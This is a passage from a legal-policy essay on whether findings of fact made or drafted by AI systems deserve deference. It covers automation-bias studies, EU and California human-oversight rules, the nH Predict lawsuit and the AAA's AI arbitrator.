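The formula makes the pessimistic assumption that the machine does worse than a human in every unclear case. If 95 pitches in 100 are clear, and umpires miss 8% of those while the machine misses none, the machine avoids 7.6 errors on the clear pitches. It adds at most five on the unclear ones, so it still makes fewer errors overall.

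Construction disputes are different. If informed judges would still disagree about 40 files in 100, the human error rate on the other 60 would have to exceed the machine's by more than 66 percentage points. People rarely pay lawyers to fight over clear cases, so such a consensus is unlikely in most litigation.

The next possibility is comparison, which requires an agreed goal, a way to measure it and a test in which the machine does better. Bail decisions look promising because researchers can count how many released defendants miss court or get arrested again. One study that Hasday cites estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same proportion of defendants. Critics answer that a defendant may miss a hearing because a child is sick rather than to flee, and that arrests partly reflect where the police patrol.

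Hasday proposes randomly assigning cases to human and AI judges on the same court and measuring how often a higher court agrees with each. This would be a reasonable test of legal rulings made from documents, but a poor test of findings of fact, because higher courts defer to those. An AI system that always believed the more expensive expert might rarely be reversed, since the evidence would usually be enough to support its findings. A better test would use disputes in which the truth came out later, for example because someone dug up the wall. Hasday suggests a similar test for judging witness credibility, using transcripts of trials in which DNA tests later showed who was right.

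The last of the three grounds for trusting the machine is process, or how it decides. Hasday imagines a system that predicts how every qualified judge in a district would rule and then follows the majority. He justifies this with Condorcet's theorem, provided that the question has two possible answers and that the judges are equally qualified, decide independently and are equally likely to get the case.

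The majority of judges' predicted votes can differ from the ruling a randomly assigned judge would most likely make. Suppose that two judges each have a two-thirds chance of granting a motion and a third judge is certain to deny it. Counting each judge's most likely vote gives two to one for granting it, but if the court assigned one of the three at random, the chance of a denial would be five in nine. Findings of fact raise a more basic problem, because a judge's past rulings are little help in predicting whether that judge would believe a particular expert about a particular membrane.

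### Why the strike zone can be final

For the 2026 season, Major League Baseball adopted a version of the automated system in which a human umpire still calls each pitch. Each team gets a small number of challenges, and the machine's call on a challenged pitch is final. A team keeps a challenge that succeeds, which encourages teams to save challenges for clear mistakes. In legal terms, the machine reviews the umpire's finding of fact de novo.

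People accept this largely because they trust the measurement. The system locates the ball to within a fraction of an inch, so nobody has to decide whom to believe. The league also had to decide which strike zone to use. The rulebook's zone is three-dimensional, and in the minor leagues the machine at first called strikes on pitches that barely clipped the zone's front or back edge and looked like balls to everyone watching. The league then switched to a two-dimensional zone that matched what players and fans expected.

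The same kind of finality could work for some legal facts. The owner and contractor could agree to uncover the membrane, test it under water pressure and treat the result as final, which might be reasonable even if a computer produced the reading. An AI system that reads two experts' reports, however, has no access to the membrane and must decide which account is more plausible.

### Does de novo review add errors?

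The best argument for narrow review is that a reviewer who is less accurate than the model should not be allowed to overrule it. Suppose the model decides 90 of every 100 files correctly, the reviewer decides 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72 files | 18 files |
| Model wrong | 8 files | 2 files |

The reviewer and the model disagree about 26 files. Under de novo review, the reviewer's decision replaces the model's in all 26, which corrects 8 of the model's errors and adds 18 new ones. The institution has therefore paid for a review that lowers its accuracy from 90% to 80%. On these numbers the argument is correct, and a reviewer's sincere belief in the contractor's expert does not rebut it. The argument also counts against protecting the reviewer's overrides, since that would preserve the 18 new errors.

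However, some disagreements with the model are much better founded than others. Suppose that in 6 of the 26 files the reviewer can point to a specific mistake, such as photographs of the wrong house, and is right about 5 of them. If the reviewer can override the model only in those 6 files, accuracy rises to 94%. That is better than either the model or the reviewer alone, though it depends on people being able to recognize the model's clear mistakes. Clear error review would allow these corrections, while the rules for arbitral awards would block most of them. The accuracy argument therefore supports deferring to the model in close cases, but not keeping its gross errors.

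The 90% also has to hold for the files that people send for review. Suppose a developer's system processes 1,000 payment claims. It gets 99% right among the 900 where nothing is really in dispute, and 60% right among the 100 where the experts conflict. The developer can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But people mostly seek review of the difficult 100, where a reviewer who is right 70% of the time would improve the results even under de novo review.

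A deployer that wants reviewers to defer to its system because it is accurate should therefore have to show that the system is more accurate than the actual reviewers on contested files where someone later established the truth. The published experiments do not come close to showing this for a dispute like the one over the basement wall. Models are improving quickly, so such evidence may well arrive. It would then be a good reason to stop reviewers from overriding a model merely because they would have believed the other expert.

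## Human sign-off: when a finding is a person's own, and when it should be protected

When deployers ask people to accept a model's finding, they usually cite a person's sign-off as well as the model's accuracy. Sign-off can range from a careful reading of the file to a click, and only some sign-offs produce a finding that the person can be said to have made.

### Approving an output and trying a fact

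In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged treatments that did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna answered that the program dealt with payment after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. A doctor approved every denial, but nobody can weigh a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so any finding about the patient was the program's.

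To try a fact, a person has to look at the evidence on both sides and reach a conclusion that could have gone the other way. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates two questions that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to blur: where the person sits in the process, and whether the person forms a judgment independently of the machine or through it. The person is a gate if nothing happens without their approval, and a switch if the system runs by default but they can step in. Any mandatory sign-off, even a routine one, makes the person a gate, but it doesn't establish whether they judged anything.

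In the waterproofing dispute, one reviewer might read both experts' reports and the site diary, while another reads only the model's two-page summary of them. If the summary leaves out the trench that the gardener dug against the wall, the second reviewer could be honest, careful and well paid and still have no chance of noticing the mistake.

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* retells a case that shows the value of genuine human review. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because of an incorrect automated background check. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

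Institutions also put people in the loop for reasons unrelated to finding facts. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, slowing a process down and giving the law somebody to hold accountable. The paper uses the term "MABA-MABA trap" for policymakers' mistake of adding a person to address a machine's weaknesses and assuming that each will make up for the other's faults. The name comes from an old engineering list of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Having a person there to take the blame may be useful, but it is not a reason to protect that person's findings.

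### What the law requires of the person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if the effects are legal or similarly significant. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then they can normally ask for human intervention and contest the result. The article does not define how much human involvement is enough to take a decision outside its scope. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

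The EU's Court of Justice tightened the test in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a lender's employee signs every refusal. The same reasoning could apply to a model's finding that a reviewer nearly always adopts. However, Article 22 protects only individuals, so a contractor's company could not use it.

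Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

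None of these oversight duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's third annex and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The annex covers hiring, credit, systems that help courts interpret facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. An AI arbitrator in a European waterproofing dispute could well fall under it.

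The European Commission has not yet explained what adequate oversight looks like. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, cover only which systems count as high-risk, and say that separate guidance on the requirements will follow. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026. The draft does state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

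California's privacy regulator has written the most specific test. Its rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses must comply with the main duties from January 1, 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about jobs, housing, education, health care or lending. A business can avoid them by showing human involvement, meaning that a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must usually let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

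| Rule | Knowledge | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Competence to change the decision; considers all relevant data | No minimum | Can change the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understands the system's limits; can interpret its output; has training | No minimum | Can disregard, override, reverse or stop |
| California's rules | Can interpret the output; analyzes it with other relevant information | No minimum | Can make or change the decision |

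The lack of a minimum review time matters because time is the easiest requirement to cut. A reviewer with a law degree and full authority to override the model can't analyze two expert reports in ninety seconds. The duty to consider the relevant information arguably implies enough time to do so, but a regulator would have to prove this case by case.

Under the GDPR and in California, a deployer can avoid some duties by showing that a person was involved, so it has an incentive to describe a weak check as a strong one. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that most AI systems may escape the GDPR's protections in this way. The AI Act does not create this incentive, because a high-risk system stays high-risk whoever signs off on its decisions.

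None of the three expressly stops a deployer from punishing reviewers who disagree with its system. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, does so for companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. The people who oversee those companies' automated systems must have authority to override them, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job.

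### How well people catch a model's mistakes

In 2022, Ben Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, published a critique of 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them and, worse, that the policies give agencies an excuse to adopt flawed algorithms, because a person is there to take responsibility. He proposed that agencies justify both the algorithm and the planned form of oversight with evidence, then submit that justification to the public for approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the same shift from human to institutional oversight for the AI Act.

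Experiments with doctors support much of the first argument. In one from 2023, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group chose the correct category about 80% of the time and the most experienced about 82%. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group was correct only about 46% of the time, compared with about 20% for the least experienced.

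Automation bias can cause a large share of the errors people make with AI even when the system is working well. Wang and colleagues (2023) had forty clinicians look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI. The AI raised their accuracy from about 87% to 96%. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI, a finding Bauer (2026) cites in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. Of every 100 scans, then, the clinicians misread about 13 without AI and fewer than four with it, and the AI had misled them on fewer than two of those.

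Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, seems right to draw the narrower lesson that a regulator can check whether a deployer appointed and trained a reviewer, but cannot easily tell whether the reviewer would catch a mistake.

Training people to be aware of the problem doesn't solve it either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken twenty hours of training in AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on some cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, although they were free to ignore the advice. This gives reason to doubt that the AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of the problem will work. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that a provider might think displaying a notice is enough to meet that duty, and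 that the duty falls on the provider although the deployer controls many of the causes, such as the reviewer's workload.

Officials do not always defer to machines more than to people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which an algorithm had helped to wrongly accuse parents of benefits fraud, which may have made them wary. The findings ease the concern that reviewers defer to machines in particular, but reviewers who defer too readily to both machines and people would still be a poor check.

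Even without a deference problem, the work is hard to do well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists twenty minutes to check an AI system's grades on 82 student answers, or about fifteen seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Faas and colleagues adopt a list of four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to intervene, control over their own conduct, which a tired person may lack, and the motivation to do the job properly. The legal tests mainly cover power and knowledge.

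### When people depart from algorithmic advice

A reviewer who resists automation bias may still make results worse by disagreeing with the AI in the wrong cases. Much of the evidence for this comes from bail decisions.

The 24.7% estimate that Hasday cites comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used records of more than half a million defendants in New York City. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail. Its choices prevented more crime than those of stricter judges who jailed as many people. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed a hearing. The judges never saw the algorithm's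 ratings, so the study shows that people predict badly but not that they are bad at deciding when to override an algorithm.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who saw an algorithm's bail recommendations and could override them. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it. Those judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to a striking event.

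Employers show a similar pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overrode the test results hired people who left sooner.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges gave longer sentences to felony defendants with high risk scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, yet reoffending did not clearly fall. This was partly because judges remained lenient toward young defendants, who reoffend more. Many judges think a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old. That is a respectable reason for a shorter sentence and has nothing to do with prediction, even though these decisions count as mistakes when measured as predictions.

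This defense of overrides is much weaker for a finding of fact. A reviewer may feel sorry for a small contractor who needs the $90,000, but that has no bearing on whether the membrane is sound. On a pure question of fact, no second goal could justify a less accurate answer.

Other studies are more favorable to human judgment. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied staff who screened calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, while a technical fault made their risk tool show some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although they did not know about the fault. In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that risk recommendations did not significantly improve a judge's decisions about cash bail, but that replacing the judge with the risk score would have made those decisions worse.

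These results are reasonably consistent. People improve on a model's decisions when they know a relevant fact missing from its inputs or can see that those inputs are wrong, but they usually make the decisions worse when they have the same information and simply weigh it differently. Wilson and colleagues report a matching result from Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. If that pattern holds, reviewers will do more harm as models improve, unless they change how they review.

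### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, went further in 2020, arguing that people should not have a general right to a human decision and that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" might serve them better.

He considers several reasons for wanting a human to decide. The most obvious is accuracy, but he thinks the evidence usually favors the machine on tasks that either could do. Another is that people want to take part and give their reasons. He replies that the law often lets them do so only through a lawyer or within tight formal limits, so it doesn't seem to value personal involvement for its own sake. A third is that machines judge people by statistics about groups, but he answers that human judges often do the same.

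He takes the worry about power more seriously. Algorithms tend to help governments and large companies, which already have the advantage, but he doubts that scattered individuals could correct this by each demanding a human. On automation bias, he wrote that there was no strong evidence of it yet for machine learning and that frequent audits might deal with it better. The experiments with doctors have since provided such evidence. This doesn't weaken his conclusion much, because a right to a human does little good if the human approves whatever the machine produces.

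Huq uses "well-calibrated" to mean, at a minimum, that the system does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards of performance. He leaves the details for later work. He also gives an example of what people can lose by insisting on a human. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective tool for locating defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and people relying on their own judgment then found far fewer.

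The Flint example is strong partly because workers could check the answer by digging up the pipe. Huq accepts that machines are unsuitable where nobody can measure the right answer, where the question is about cause, or where it involves moral judgment, and he thinks this excludes many matters that now go to trial. The waterproofing dispute is about cause, since the parties disagree over whether water came in through gaps or because of the trench. Huq was writing about systems that find patterns in past data, and he thought the limit on causal questions might disappear within ten years. Today's models can discuss causes fluently, but there is still little evidence that they can tell which of two experts is right.

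A right to calibration alone also leaves a gap, because calibration describes how a system performs across many cases. A system that is right 98% of the time can still give Catherine Taylor somebody else's record. Huq could fairly answer that no human process guarantees her more than a good average either. But a deployer could owe people both protections, with a tested system for everyone and a reviewer who will look at any specific fact a person disputes.

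### A jury-like rule for reviewers

If a deployer does offer such a reviewer, it should have to respect the reviewer's answer. A rule based on the jury would work as follows.

The reviewer must examine the evidence itself and not just the model's account of it. Ideally, the reviewer writes down a provisional answer before seeing the model's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this kind of procedure made people less likely to follow bad AI advice, although they disliked using it. The reviewer must also be free to disagree with the model, which requires enough time to read the file and the authority to reject the model's finding without a supervisor's consent. A finding made under these conditions is the reviewer's own, whether or not it agrees with the model's.

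The deployer must not penalize the reviewer for disagreeing. Bushell's Case gave jurors this protection, and the Platform Work Directive gives similar protection to people who oversee automated systems. The deployer could still dismiss a reviewer who took a bribe or never opened the files. It could not set a target for agreement with the model or use the reviewer's override rate in a performance review.

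Finally, the deployer may replace the finding only by sending the file to another reviewer who meets the same conditions, much as a judge who sets aside a verdict must usually leave the facts to a second jury. The deployer must also state its grounds in writing. Suitable grounds would include a conflict of interest, a document that the reviewer overlooked or a finding with no evidence behind it. A conflict between the finding and the model's output would not be enough. The output might well alert the deployer to an overlooked document, but the deployer would have to cite the document itself.

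Requiring grounds for another review matters because a deployer could otherwise pass the file along until a reviewer agreed with the model. Suppose the evidence favors the contractor, so that any competent reviewer has a 70% chance of finding the membrane sound. With one reviewer, the owner wins 30% of the time. If the deployer can keep trying, the owner's chance rises to 51% with up to two reviewers and 83% with up to five, even if every reviewer is independent and honest.

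The rule would bind the deployer but not the person the decision goes against. If the reviewer agrees with the model and the contractor goes unpaid, the contractor keeps whatever right he had to go to court or arbitration. A jury's verdict limits what both parties can do next, but a jury is independent of them, while a reviewer usually works for the deployer.

### The rule in the $90,000 dispute

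Suppose the owner is the housing developer with several hundred contractors, and its AI system has found gaps in the membrane. A reviewer spends three hours on the file. She notices that the site diary records a dry basement until the week of the trench, and finds that the membrane was sound.

The developer's manager thinks the reviewer is wrong. He is not allowed to run the file through the system again and adopt the new output, give the file to a colleague who overrides the system less often, or lower her bonus. If he discovers that she missed an email in which the contractor admitted running out of membrane on the north wall, he can cite it as a ground for re-examination. A second reviewer will then decide the question with the email in front of him, and might still find for the contractor. If the manager finds no such evidence, her finding stands and the developer pays.

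If the reviewer had instead clicked "approve" after ninety seconds, her approval would get no protection, and the developer should not be able to tell a court that a qualified person had examined the dispute.

Sign-off is hardest to judge when the reviewer has checked only some of the evidence. She might spend twenty minutes on a case, read the model's summary closely and open only the owner's report. To decide whether the finding was her own, a court would need records of which documents she opened, for how long, and whether she opened them before or after seeing the model's answer. Software can easily keep these records, but time on a page is weak evidence of thought, and reviewers who know they are being timed may leave files open without reading them.

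### nH Predict: allegation and finding

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, involves similar questions. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in places such as nursing homes after leaving the hospital. In November 2023, the estates of two patients with Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for the government, sued in federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family paid for his nursing home after the insurer stopped covering it.

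The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgment and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions. The news site STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says that nH Predict is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that medical directors decide coverage using Medicare's criteria.

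The complaint also alleges an error rate of more than 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It adds that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, and we would not know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower, but it is still a bad sign if patients who appeal nearly always win.

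In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The company had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court could consider whether it had done what it said. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Tunheim made no finding on whether nH Predict made the decisions, whether it was inaccurate or whether anyone was punished for ignoring it.

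Outside the case, a Senate subcommittee's majority staff reported in October 2024, based on company documents, that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for such care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company automated more of its process in those years, but the figures can't show that nH Predict caused the increase. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could not end coverage based only on an algorithm's predicted length of stay and had to consider the individual patient's condition.

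If the plaintiffs are right about the 1% target, the process fails the proposed rule even if a doctor with full legal authority signed every denial. An employee who risks her job by adding ten days to a patient's stay is not free to decide otherwise. If the company is right, and medical directors read each chart and freely departed from the prediction, their findings were probably their own. Ordinary evidence would settle the question: how long the doctors spent on each chart, how often they departed from the tool, and what happened to the people who did.

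The rule would have helped patients most when an employee disagreed with the tool in their favor. Suppose a clinician examines a patient's chart and finds that he cannot yet climb the stairs to his bedroom. The company could reverse her finding only through another clinician, and only on a ground such as a therapist's note showing that he had climbed them the day before. A new prediction from the same tool would not count as a ground. If the clinician found that he was ready to leave, the patient could appeal as before.

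### Would the rule entrench human error?

The override studies make this a serious objection. If nine in ten judges do worse than the algorithm when they reject its advice, a rule that protects their rejections mostly protects mistakes. The same was true in the earlier example, where the reviewer was less accurate than the model.

When the reviewer and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so overrides improve accuracy only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements. In that example, the reviewer was right in only 31% of them. A deployer can estimate this figure for its own reviewers by mixing old files whose correct answers are now known into their regular work.

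A deployer could then act on the results without reopening any finding already made. It could stop assigning contested files to reviewers who do badly on the test files and give more to those who do well. The results for the best 10% in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study suggest that the gains could be large. This is an advantage over juries, since nobody can choose jurors by their record. But a deployer that picks the test files can pick ones on which the model was right, so someone else should probably choose them.

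Measuring accuracy in this way is compatible with the ban on penalties for disagreeing. A reviewer who overrides the model in half her files and is usually right would do well on the test, while one who always agrees with it would fail every file the model got wrong. But it will be harder to separate accuracy from disagreement where the truth rarely comes out, because the deployer has no good measure of error and will be tempted to use disagreement instead.

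The deployer could also limit reviewers' power from the start. It might let them reject the model's finding only when they can identify a specific mistake, which gave the best accuracy in the earlier example, and then fully protect those rejections. But the deployer could then no longer claim that a person decides each case. Under California's rules, a reviewer who may not act on her own reading of the evidence probably lacks the authority that human involvement requires, so people would have the right to opt out or appeal.

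That seems the right tradeoff. The objection shows that many institutions should not give reviewers full discretion, and it may justify having no routine sign-off where models are clearly better. But it does not justify telling the public that a person decides while punishing or replacing anyone who decides wrongly.

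## Narrow review by consent: AI in arbitration

American courts enforce arbitrators' awards without asking whether the arbitrator got the facts right. The losing party therefore usually can't get a court to look at the facts, although someone who loses an insurance claim because of an AI system usually can. If an AI system drafts the award and an arbitrator signs it, courts treat the system's findings the same way. Of anything in current law, arbitration comes closest to giving findings prepared by an AI system the protection that a jury's findings have, but that protection comes from the parties' agreement rather than the Constitution.

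### What a court may correct

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to confirm an award, which makes it enforceable like any judgment, unless an exception applies. Section 10 lists the grounds for vacating (setting aside) an award. The table applies these grounds to the waterproofing dispute.

| Ground in section 10 | What the contractor might show |
|---|---|
| Someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means | The owner forged the photographs, and the contractor could not have discovered this in time |
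| The arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt | The arbitrator hid a stake in the owner's business |
| The arbitrator committed misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence | The arbitrator refused to read the contractor's expert report |
| The arbitrator exceeded his or her powers, or made no definite award | The arbitrator also ruled on a second house that was not part of the dispute |

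All of these concern how somebody behaved, not whether the membrane really had gaps. Section 11 lets a court correct an obvious miscalculation, but not reweigh the evidence.

The U.S. Supreme Court showed how narrow this review is in *Major League Baseball Players Association v. Garvey* (2001). Steve Garvey, a former player, said that collusion among team owners had cost him a contract extension, and he produced a letter from his team's former president admitting it. The arbitrator did not believe the letter because the president had earlier testified that there was no collusion. The court of appeals found the arbitrator's reasoning irrational and ruled for Garvey. The Supreme Court reversed, repeating that an honest arbitrator's "improvident, even silly" fact-finding is no reason to refuse enforcement. *Garvey* was a labor case under a different statute, but courts take much the same approach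 under the Federal Arbitration Act.

Parties cannot agree to a stricter check by a court under the Act. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant had agreed that a court should vacate the award if substantial evidence did not support the arbitrator's findings. The Supreme Court refused to enforce that term, holding that the Act's grounds for vacating an award are exclusive. The same rule would apply to two companies that wanted a cheap AI finding with a judge to catch gross errors. They could agree to a private appeal instead. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest American arbitration provider, has optional rules that let an appeal panel correct clearly erroneous findings of fact.

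A court that vacates an award normally leaves the facts to another arbitration instead of deciding the dispute itself. Similarly, a judge who sets aside a verdict usually leaves the facts to another jury.

### The $90,000 dispute before the AI arbitrator

The AAA and its international division announced on November 3, 2025, that their AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool from a major arbitral institution to generate awards. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and experts then refined it. Past awards record what arbitrators decided, which may differ from what happened. If arbitrators have tended to believe the more polished expert witness, the system could have learned to do the same.

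Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the contractor would pay $2,500 to file his $90,000 claim, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The owner would have ten business days to agree to the process. If he refuses but the contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator. If the owner agrees, both men consent to have the AI system write a "preliminary decision" and a human arbitrator review and finalize it.

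The contractor then has ten business days to submit his evidence, the owner has ten to answer, and the contractor has ten more to reply. The AI system summarizes the claims and exhibits, and the parties can correct its summaries. If the system missed the gardener's trench, the contractor could point that out before anyone decided the case.

The AI system also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest. If a party objects on a ground such as bias, the AAA will remove the arbitrator, but the AI system selects the replacement. It is odd to let a system choose the person who checks its work. The rules give no criteria for the choice, and the review would have little value if the system came to select mostly arbitrators who rarely changed its drafts.

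According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the arbitrator edits the system's summary of the key issues, then comments on its analysis of them. The system then drafts an award, which she can approve, edit or rewrite. She must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. If both sides use all their time, the case takes about nine weeks, not counting the feedback stage.

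Suppose the draft finds that the membrane had gaps, and the arbitrator signs it. She may have read both experts' reports and agreed, or automation bias may have led her to accept a draft she would otherwise have rejected. The contractor has almost no way to find out which happened, because the parties never see the system's analysis or its draft award, and they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in any later lawsuit. This resembles the secrecy of the jury room, but with no stated exception like the one that lets jurors testify about outside influence.

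The AAA has one good reason to keep the draft private. An arbitrator might hesitate to reverse it if the loser would learn that he had won in the draft. But the AAA could avoid that problem by publishing how often arbitrators change the outcome across all cases.

If the contractor notices after the award that the owner's photographs show a different house, he is probably too late to change the result. He has ten business days to ask for corrections, but the arbitrator may fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. A court could help if he proved that the owner had deceived the arbitrator, but probably not if everyone had made an honest mistake. The parties could have avoided this risk by agreeing at the start to a non-binding award, which the rules allow, but then the contractor could win and still not get paid.

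### What the AAA has published

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises cost savings of at least 35% and decisions 20–25% faster, and describes these as early results. But its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures three weeks before the launch, so they must have come from testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a more ambitious AAA figure for speed, a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45.

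The system had not issued an award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). In May it was still limited to construction cases. The AAA has since opened it to two-party, documents-only commercial disputes, and told Bloomberg Government that it expects to eventually move into areas such as consumer and employment law.

There is less evidence of accuracy. AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a presentation by its chief technology officer, describes tests on completed cases and a benchmark of "human parity", but gives no scores or revision rate. Matching past arbitrators would be a reasonable standard for a service that replaces some of their work, but it wouldn't show that either the arbitrators or the system found the facts correctly.

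The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction. The association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes the simulator as a separate tool for planning and settlement, though the AAA says that the AI arbitrator powers it. A developer with several hundred contractors could use the simulator to learn which kinds of expert report do well, while a contractor with one dispute would have far less reason to practice.

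### Arbitrus

A startup called Fortuna Arbitration wants to remove the human arbitrator altogether. Its founders and a co-author describe their product, Arbitrus, in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025). They say Arbitrus performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They expect private AI arbitration to replace much of the public court system.

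Their evidence is a test of their own product, Arbitrus, on 100 hypothetical disputes. They report no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. Even if those figures are right, they mostly show that Arbitrus writes complete decisions without inventing things. An arbitrator can do that and still believe the wrong expert. Because the disputes were hypothetical, no one could later check the findings against physical evidence, such as by digging up a basement wall.

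The price is also less impressive for small disputes. In a case worth less than $75,000, Gandall and colleagues estimate that an efficient human arbitrator charging $500 an hour would cost $10,500, and that Arbitrus could handle the case for about half that. But the AAA charges a claimant $2,500, including a human arbitrator.

At the same rate of $500 an hour, however, $2,500 would pay for at most five hours of an arbitrator's time, and less if the AAA kept any of the money. That is enough to read two expert reports carefully, but an arbitrator with a thick file would have a strong incentive to rely on the summaries.

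### An award with invented authorities

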